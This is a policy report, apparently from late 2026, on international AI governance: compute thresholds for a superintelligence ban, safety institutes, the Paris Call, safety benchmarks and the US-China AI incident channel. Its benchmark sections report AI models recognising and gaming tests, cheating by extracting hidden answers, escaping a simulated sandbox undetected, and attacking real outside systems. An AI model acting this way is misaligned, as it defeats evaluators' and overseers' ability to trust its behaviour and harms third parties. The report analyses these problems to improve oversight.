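Thresholds become less effective as training requires less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10²², and 16 undeclared H100s could train it in 27 days instead of two years. The requirement can also drop suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold on its own.

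Supporters reply that officials can lower the thresholds. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days while the council decided. But repeated reductions would eventually reach ordinary home computers, and Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring those would be wrong. The agreement therefore depends on its research restrictions, which are meant to slow the improvements that make lower thresholds necessary. These restrictions are the hardest part to verify, because a few people with common equipment could break them in secret.

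A cap on training also misses improvements from using more computation when a model runs. The draft assumed in 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. That assumption is much weaker now that AI companies use their models extensively in their own work. Inspectors would also have to watch how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive than watching how developers train new ones.

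Developers have published the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many powerful models, and nobody can recall the copies. MIRI's draft therefore leaves people free to use old models and forbids only large-scale retraining, which takes enough chips for inspectors to notice. This approach is reasonable as long as the published models are not very dangerous in themselves, but it becomes weaker each time a more capable model is released. Scher and colleagues use the same point to argue against waiting.

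Critics also argue that a ban would reward whoever broke it. Supporters agree that a pause by one country would help its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Supporters therefore say the agreement must cover everyone, with chip controls to slow outsiders and inspections to catch violators. They add that violators would gain nothing from building an AI that killed them too.

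That last argument would persuade only governments that share MIRI's fears. A leader who expected to control superintelligence would see an enormous gain from cheating, and would be harder to deter than one tempted by a few extra missiles. Scher and colleagues' draft also keeps existing chips and relies on monitoring, so a state that openly broke the agreement could start training quickly. Destroying the chips and their factories might delay that training by a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of current AI.

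The last major objection is that enforcement would concentrate power. The United States and China would decide which training other countries could carry out, and officials everywhere would track AI researchers. A device that can switch off chips to enforce a treaty could also be used as a weapon. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence, possibly a company run by a handful of people, might gain unrivalled power.

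This reply compares the agreement only with a future in which someone builds superintelligence. It does not show that two rival governments would use their authority fairly in the meantime. Baker and colleagues propose more practical safeguards: limiting verification to large-scale computing, using technology that keeps secrets from the inspectors, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. These measures would make abuse harder, but smaller countries would still depend on the states that supplied and controlled the chips.

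### What governments wanted in late 2026

The United States has refused to slow AI development. In September 2026 Trump played down the danger while AI companies increasingly called for a slower pace, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that he also brought together leading executives that month to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. The industry was divided. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed. The American chemical industry was much more united when it helped win support for the chemical weapons ban.

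The United States also has a strategic reason to refuse. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead. China would have less to lose from a cap set at a level both countries have already passed.

Chinese official language about advanced AI became more alarmed in November 2026. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Such an essay can show what officials are willing to discuss, but it does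 not commit the government to accepting a limit or foreign inspectors.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has come closest to asking for binding oversight. In September he warned that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Summit participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

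Guterres suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He did not propose a cap on training or a ban on superintelligence. The next day he told the Security Council that states also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he repeated his call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but for frontier AI he asked for something closer to shared safety standards. Governments would have until late 2027 to produce it, about a year after the deadline in the red-lines appeal. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to act.

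## Shared testing, reporting and safety benchmarks for AI

Much of what Guterres asked for in November 2026 was already happening voluntarily. Government institutes were testing AI models and comparing their methods, and companies were publishing how they managed risks. A state could take part without limiting what its AI companies built.

### The network of government institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. A year later, several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose mission statement listed research and testing among its four priorities. The network is not based on a treaty and has no power over companies. Institute staff often see models before release, but they usually need the company's consent.

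The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, but Chinese research organisations formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The network therefore helps allies compare methods but does not let the United States and China see each other's testing.

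In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlights the removal of "safety", which Britain and the United States had already dropped from their own institutes' names that year. The narrower focus on measurement may help hold the network together, since governments can agree on how to measure a model even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

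### The joint testing exercises

The network's first three joint exercises examined the methods of testing as much as the models.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text, and several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
| February 2025 | Two models with published weights, using more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages | Safeguards and automated graders are less reliable in some languages |
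| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Testers need common methods for agents before they can compare scores |

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which was meant to show whether and how test results change with language, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This matters because a safeguard that works only in English is easy to avoid. The prompts covered subjects such as violent crime and privacy, and both people and software judged the answers.

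The third exercise tested agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led that on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). American staff had helped to lead the first exercise, but the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants in the second, and UK AISI does not list it among those in the third.

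None of these exercises certified a model as safe. Their most useful lesson for diplomacy is that two competent teams can get different results because of minor choices, such as the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Allies can discuss such a difference and repeat the test, but rivals might take it for cheating, so they would have to agree on the details of the test before running it.

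### Company reports and safety frameworks

The Group of Seven (G7) democracies began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a framework for developers to report how they follow the code. Developers answer a standard seven-part questionnaire on subjects including how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

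Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, but no Chinese company did. Companies can leave out whatever they would rather not discuss, as states can in their yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. However, anyone can read every company's report, which is not true of all the declarations.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a more demanding promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A typical framework links test results to precautions. If tests show that a model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company must protect it better against theft and misuse before releasing it.

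Each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. Downs and colleagues would predict such changes when an ambitious promise carries no penalty for breaking it.

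Lawmakers have made parts of the voluntary system compulsory. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. These laws support the stepping-stone hypothesis within single jurisdictions, though neither binds a Chinese company that stays out of those markets.

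### Scientific assessments

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on AI's abilities, risks and safeguards without recommending policies. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report found that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how models perform in use, and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

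The United Nations General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on non-military AI. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel includes Chinese and American scientists.

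These bodies can give negotiators a common account of the facts, which helps because governments that disagree about the danger will not agree on a response. But their members work mainly from published research, and companies keep much of the best evidence about new models private.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It is a voluntary declaration that combines transparency measures with a promise to develop shared safety standards. The signatories undertook to do the following:

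- Governments, researchers and developers would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format and build a public repository of testing tools.
- Developers would disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and keep a way to shut the models down, including during training.
- Developers would support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
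- All of them would share information about serious incidents, and governments would give whistleblowers a confidential way to report concerns.

Six governments signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the French firm Mistral AI and the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new signatories, which explains the three added governments but not Sakana AI's absence.

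The published texts also differ on whether to include the sensitive word "verification". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list it among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version mentions only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. None of the three creates a verification system.

The missing signatories matter more than these discrepancies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration also sets no common limits on risk. It falls short of the UN's 2013 test for transparency measures because it gives no dates and does not say how anyone would verify that signatories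 had complied.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was also vague, and governments added inspections 11 years later. Supporters could cite this precedent in reply, but the United States and the Soviet Union had both signed the act, so the later negotiators were strengthening a commitment that the main rivals had already made.

### How a safety benchmark works

Guterres and the signatories of the Paris Call want common methods of evaluation, and some of their supporters hope a safety benchmark could become the basis of a stronger agreement. Anyone designing such a benchmark has to make five decisions, which an invented example can illustrate.

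1. **Threat.** They decide who might do what with the model. Here, a criminal with little training uses it to break into a hospital's computers.
2. **Task.** They turn the threat into something they can test safely, such as a simulated hospital network that the model must break into.
3. **Scoring.** They measure the share of attempts that succeed, with fixed tools, time and computing power.
4. **Threshold.** They choose the score that counts as dangerous, say 20%.
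5. **Response.** They decide what the developer must do above the threshold, such as adding safeguards, restricting customers or withholding the model.

Engineers can do most of the work on the first three. The threshold and the response are political decisions, because they determine which company or country has to give something up. Governments could adopt the same test and still disagree on what to do about a score of 25%.

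The example measures a dangerous ability, so a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. A government testing a domestic company's model has little reason to try hard. Other benchmarks measure whether a model behaves well, for instance whether it avoids cheating and stays within its instructions. These need very large samples to rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100 clean runs, the rate could still be nearly 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would still fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

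### How the setup changes the score

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It did so in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to results from the test's creator, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 measures capability rather than safety, but the results of safety tests also depend on the setup.

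*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with one sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers only one task.

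OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found something similar in a broader study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling a model the correct objective of a safety test moved its scores substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong objective moved them substantially in the other. Telling it only that it was being tested made no significant difference.

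Scoring rules can matter as much as instructions. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, could escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, the model escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The institute left out the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Counting them would lower the figure to about 16%. With a 20% limit, the model would pass only if refusals were counted.

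Models can also cheat on tests. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026). METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same way.

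### Models that recognise a test

Passing a test means much less if a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2 December 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

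Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 10% of tasks otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.04 × 10% = 0.4% of runs. They would underestimate the risk in ordinary use by a factor of 25, and repeating the test would not correct the error.

A model may suspect that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic's audits looked for cases in which the suspicion affected a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the company found signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

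A safety benchmark can also make a model look less safe than it is. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, and the gap was largest for models that most often misjudged what the test was about. A government whose model failed such a benchmark would therefore have a serious argument for ignoring the result.

However, testers should be slow to accept that argument. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation at the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the situation was repeated in simulations, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said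 an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

Negotiators could more safely use a benchmark to justify concern about a model than to clear it. A treaty that automatically permitted any model with a passing score would give developers the strongest incentive to build models that recognise when they are being tested.

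### Short-lived tests, dangerous tests and selective disclosure

Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%, and the first perfect score came eight months later. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have taken 12 years to reach a mandate for an instrument. If a treaty named a particular test, every leading model might reach the top score before national parliaments ratified the treaty. A perfect score on a test of dangerous ability would still be a useful warning, but the test could not show which of two models with perfect scores was more dangerous.

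Negotiators could avoid this by writing a procedure into the treaty and letting a technical body choose the tests. The American DNA screening policy gives NIST a similar task. But if that body decided by consensus, the country with the most advanced models could delay any test its companies might fail.

Tests for dangerous abilities carry their own risks. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain information that helps a person make one. The Paris Call limits publication to non-sensitive findings for this reason, so outsiders will see the least about the most serious threats. Testing can also cause direct harm. After the July incident, the UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations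 as they ran, and redesigned the tests. The institute resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its account of GPT-5.6 Sol. In November METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A foreign government reading the assessment would have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that the government could not see.

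### Secret tests, outside evaluators and joint methods

Test designers can reduce contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test questions or answers, by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. This also makes it harder for a company to prepare its model for a particular test. But secrecy conflicts with the public repository that the Paris Call promises, and a government is unlikely to accept a bad result from a test that only its rival has seen. The two governments could write the questions together or give the task to a third party.

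A company can also let evaluators look beyond test scores. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic can require redactions, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether its findings depend on the redacted material.

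Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

This arrangement resembles managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention because evaluators see more than the public does. It guards against selective disclosure better than a test through an outside connection, because evaluators can examine internal records and question staff. However, Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. An international version would also face the trade-off between transparency and security, and China has little reason to rely on an American non-profit.

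Developers can reduce the problem of evaluation awareness by monitoring models in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which people search for bad behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track the gap between tests and real work directly. Records of real use may contain customers' private data, which makes them harder to share with a foreign government than test scores.

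Rivals can develop test methods together without sharing their models' weights or training data. They can agree on a threat, build a simulated task and each run it on their own models. The United States and China could begin exchanging testing practices this way. The governments would still have to trust each other's reported scores, but each would know what the other meant by a dangerous model. This would be useful even without an agreement on limits, since both want to prevent criminals from misusing their models.

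### Effects on release decisions

Safety frameworks have changed how companies release some models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and misuse because, after testing the model, it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model was that dangerous, but its policy required precautions unless testing could rule the danger out.

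Anthropic took a more drastic step in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations could use it to strengthen their defences. Anthropic restricted the model in response to test results, but said its safety policy had not required this. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's November release of one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply to use Mythos.

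Government testing has led to smaller changes. In 2025 American and British testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed many of them. The testers could not have blocked the product, but OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the flaws, just as nuclear operators had reasons to act on a visiting engineer's advice.

No company is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a model because of the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima reports or the institute network's joint tests. The Paris Call was less than a month old in early December 2026, and its signatories had not yet published the common framework they would need to judge a release.

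## The United States and China: crisis lines and the 2026 AI incident channel

The United States and China have had crisis lines since the late 1990s, but Chinese officials have often not answered them when American officials most wanted to talk. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create an AI incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of dangerous events. They have published very little about how it would work.

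### The record of the earlier lines

In January 1998 the two countries' defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which committed their armed forces to regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, it set no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. The governments also opened a direct telephone link between their presidents that year. But in May 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

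On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The 24 Americans made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held them for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter expressing regret. In the first hours, American diplomats struggled to get anyone in Beijing to return their calls. Officers later discussed the collision under the 1998 agreement, but it gave them no way to manage the crisis as it happened.

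The Defence Telephone Link, agreed in 2008, connects the two defence ministries. It works by appointment, so either side can decline a call. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. China had already suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California.

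American officials regard crisis lines as a safety measure that should work best when relations are worst. Chinese officials point out that most dangerous encounters happen near China's coast, because American forces patrol and gather intelligence there. In their view, making these encounters safer also makes it easier for the United States to continue those operations, so they treat agreeing to talk as a concession and refusing as a protest. Chinese officials may also stay silent because they cannot say much until their leaders settle on a position. But China announced the 2022 suspension as one of several countermeasures, which is strong evidence that it uses contact as leverage.

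The Soviet navy had more reason to cooperate, because its pursuit of American fleets also endangered its own crews. AI may be closer to the Soviet case than to the patrols off China, since the United States and China each have powerful models that could cause accidents in the other country.

### AI talks from Geneva to Beijing

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China's foreign ministry led its delegation, which also included science and industry agencies. Geopolitechs thinks China saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while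 the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The two governments had already had a similar disagreement about their military crisis lines.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not define human control or provide a way to verify compliance. It probably required little of either government, since neither had announced plans to give such decisions to a machine. Even so, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended after the change of government in Washington, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed.

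Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). During the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that China wanted to talk because of that lead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

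### The September 2026 agreement

The new talks went through trade negotiators. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

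According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this arrangement was practical because the trade teams already met often. The analysis also predicted that the AI talks would lean towards trade questions such as export controls. However, under this arrangement a tariff dispute could interrupt the discussion of AI accidents.

Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit later that week. They did not sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Instead, each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

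| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so he doesn't mean what campaigners for a ban on superintelligence mean by the word. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference would matter if American officials came to apply "super intelligence" only to the most advanced models, because an accident with an ordinary model might then qualify for a warning under the Chinese wording but not under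 the American.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They have not said which channel would handle an accident involving a military AI system.

### Bessent's speech and the November meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The two sides had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging methods would resemble the joint work of the government AI institutes, which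 China has not joined. But China's public summary did not mention testing before release.

Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Reuters reported that Trump also said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The same day, they joined Vladimir Putin in the three-way declaration on nuclear war.

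It is unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting mentions neither a session nor the incident channel. The leaders may have regarded their own conversation as the promised session. That conversation is not known to have produced a definition of an incident, a list of contacts or a shared test method. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

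### What a working channel needs

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel should have designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. These break down into four requirements. The table's last column draws on Bessent's statements and on EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Requirement | What the governments must settle | What was public in late November 2026 |
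|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which incidents require a warning | "Serious" incidents involving a country's models, with no threshold |
| Responsible office | Who sends and receives messages at any hour | Nothing, although Bessent and He had led the talks |
| Message content | Which facts to include at once and which can follow | Nothing |
| Duty to reply | How soon the other side must respond, and what it must do | Nothing |

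The nuclear accident convention of 1986 specifies what a government must report immediately and what it can report later, but the AI channel has no published equivalent. Some of the details may be in confidential papers, and publishing a telephone number would serve no purpose. Secrecy about what triggers a report is harder to justify, because AI companies will usually learn of an accident first and need to know when to tell their government. Lim and Kok identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a major gap.

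### A hypothetical incident

Accidents in the summer of 2026 showed that models can break into outside systems without anyone ordering them to. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. In July about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) adds that Anthropic later found its models had compromised three other organisations that month, and that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also acted outside the limits of a safety test.

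Suppose an American company's model escapes during a test and enters the control network of a Chinese port. It is Saturday afternoon in Beijing and about two in the morning in Washington. Chinese engineers can see that the intrusion comes from American servers but not whether anyone ordered it. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation.

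The first problem is that the two countries have not agreed when to use the channel. Because the port is still working, American officials might see a minor software fault while Chinese officials see an attack on essential infrastructure. Without an agreed threshold, the Americans have a reason to wait until they know more, but their explanation becomes less believable with each hour. A rule covering any unauthorised entry into the other country's infrastructure, whether or not it caused damage, would remove that reason to wait.

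The company must then reach an official with the authority to send a warning. Bessent's department has led the talks, but most of the government's cyber specialists work elsewhere. In Beijing, someone must be able to accept the message without first seeking political approval.

In a useful first message, American officials would give the time of the escape, the network affected, the internet addresses the model was using and the steps the company was taking to stop it. They would also say that nobody had ordered the intrusion. They would probably not explain how the model got in, because that could expose the model's abilities or a software flaw that their own spies wanted to use.

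Chinese engineers could check some of this. If the traffic from the listed addresses stopped at the promised time, the American account would be more credible but not proven, because an intelligence agency caught in the act could also blame a runaway model and stop the traffic. The channel could therefore help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but a real attacker could also use it to make a false excuse.

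Finally, the Americans need a reply. If they hear nothing, they cannot know whether China is investigating quietly or preparing to retaliate. China's past behaviour suggests it might not answer. The governments could reduce this danger by requiring the recipient to confirm within an hour that the message had arrived. Confirming receipt would not mean accepting the American explanation or agreeing to talks, so Beijing might find it easier to promise than a conversation between ministers.

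### Doubts about the talks

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, agrees that a notification system is easily achievable but questions whether the governments will use it effectively. He doesn't expect it to slow the competition between them much. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The two countries also deeply distrust each other. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. New American restrictions on AI chips emerged around the time of the Shenzhen summit, and analysts expected them to test the truce (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)). Chinese officials already object to measures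 that would stop their companies from catching up, and the chip restrictions give them more reason to suspect that safety talks are also meant to hold those companies back.

As long as the same officials handle chips and AI accidents, China could suspend the AI channel in response to a chip restriction, as it suspended the maritime talks because of Taiwan. Supporters can reply that Washington and Moscow kept their hotline throughout an arms race, but the two governments did not run it through trade negotiators. Brookings lists the dialogue's relationship to chip controls among the questions the governments still have to settle.

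Both sides may also fear giving away intelligence. A warning can reveal what a model can do, which defences failed and how quickly the government noticed. The United States might lose more from exchanging these details because its models are ahead. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that the two sides start by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

### The case for talking

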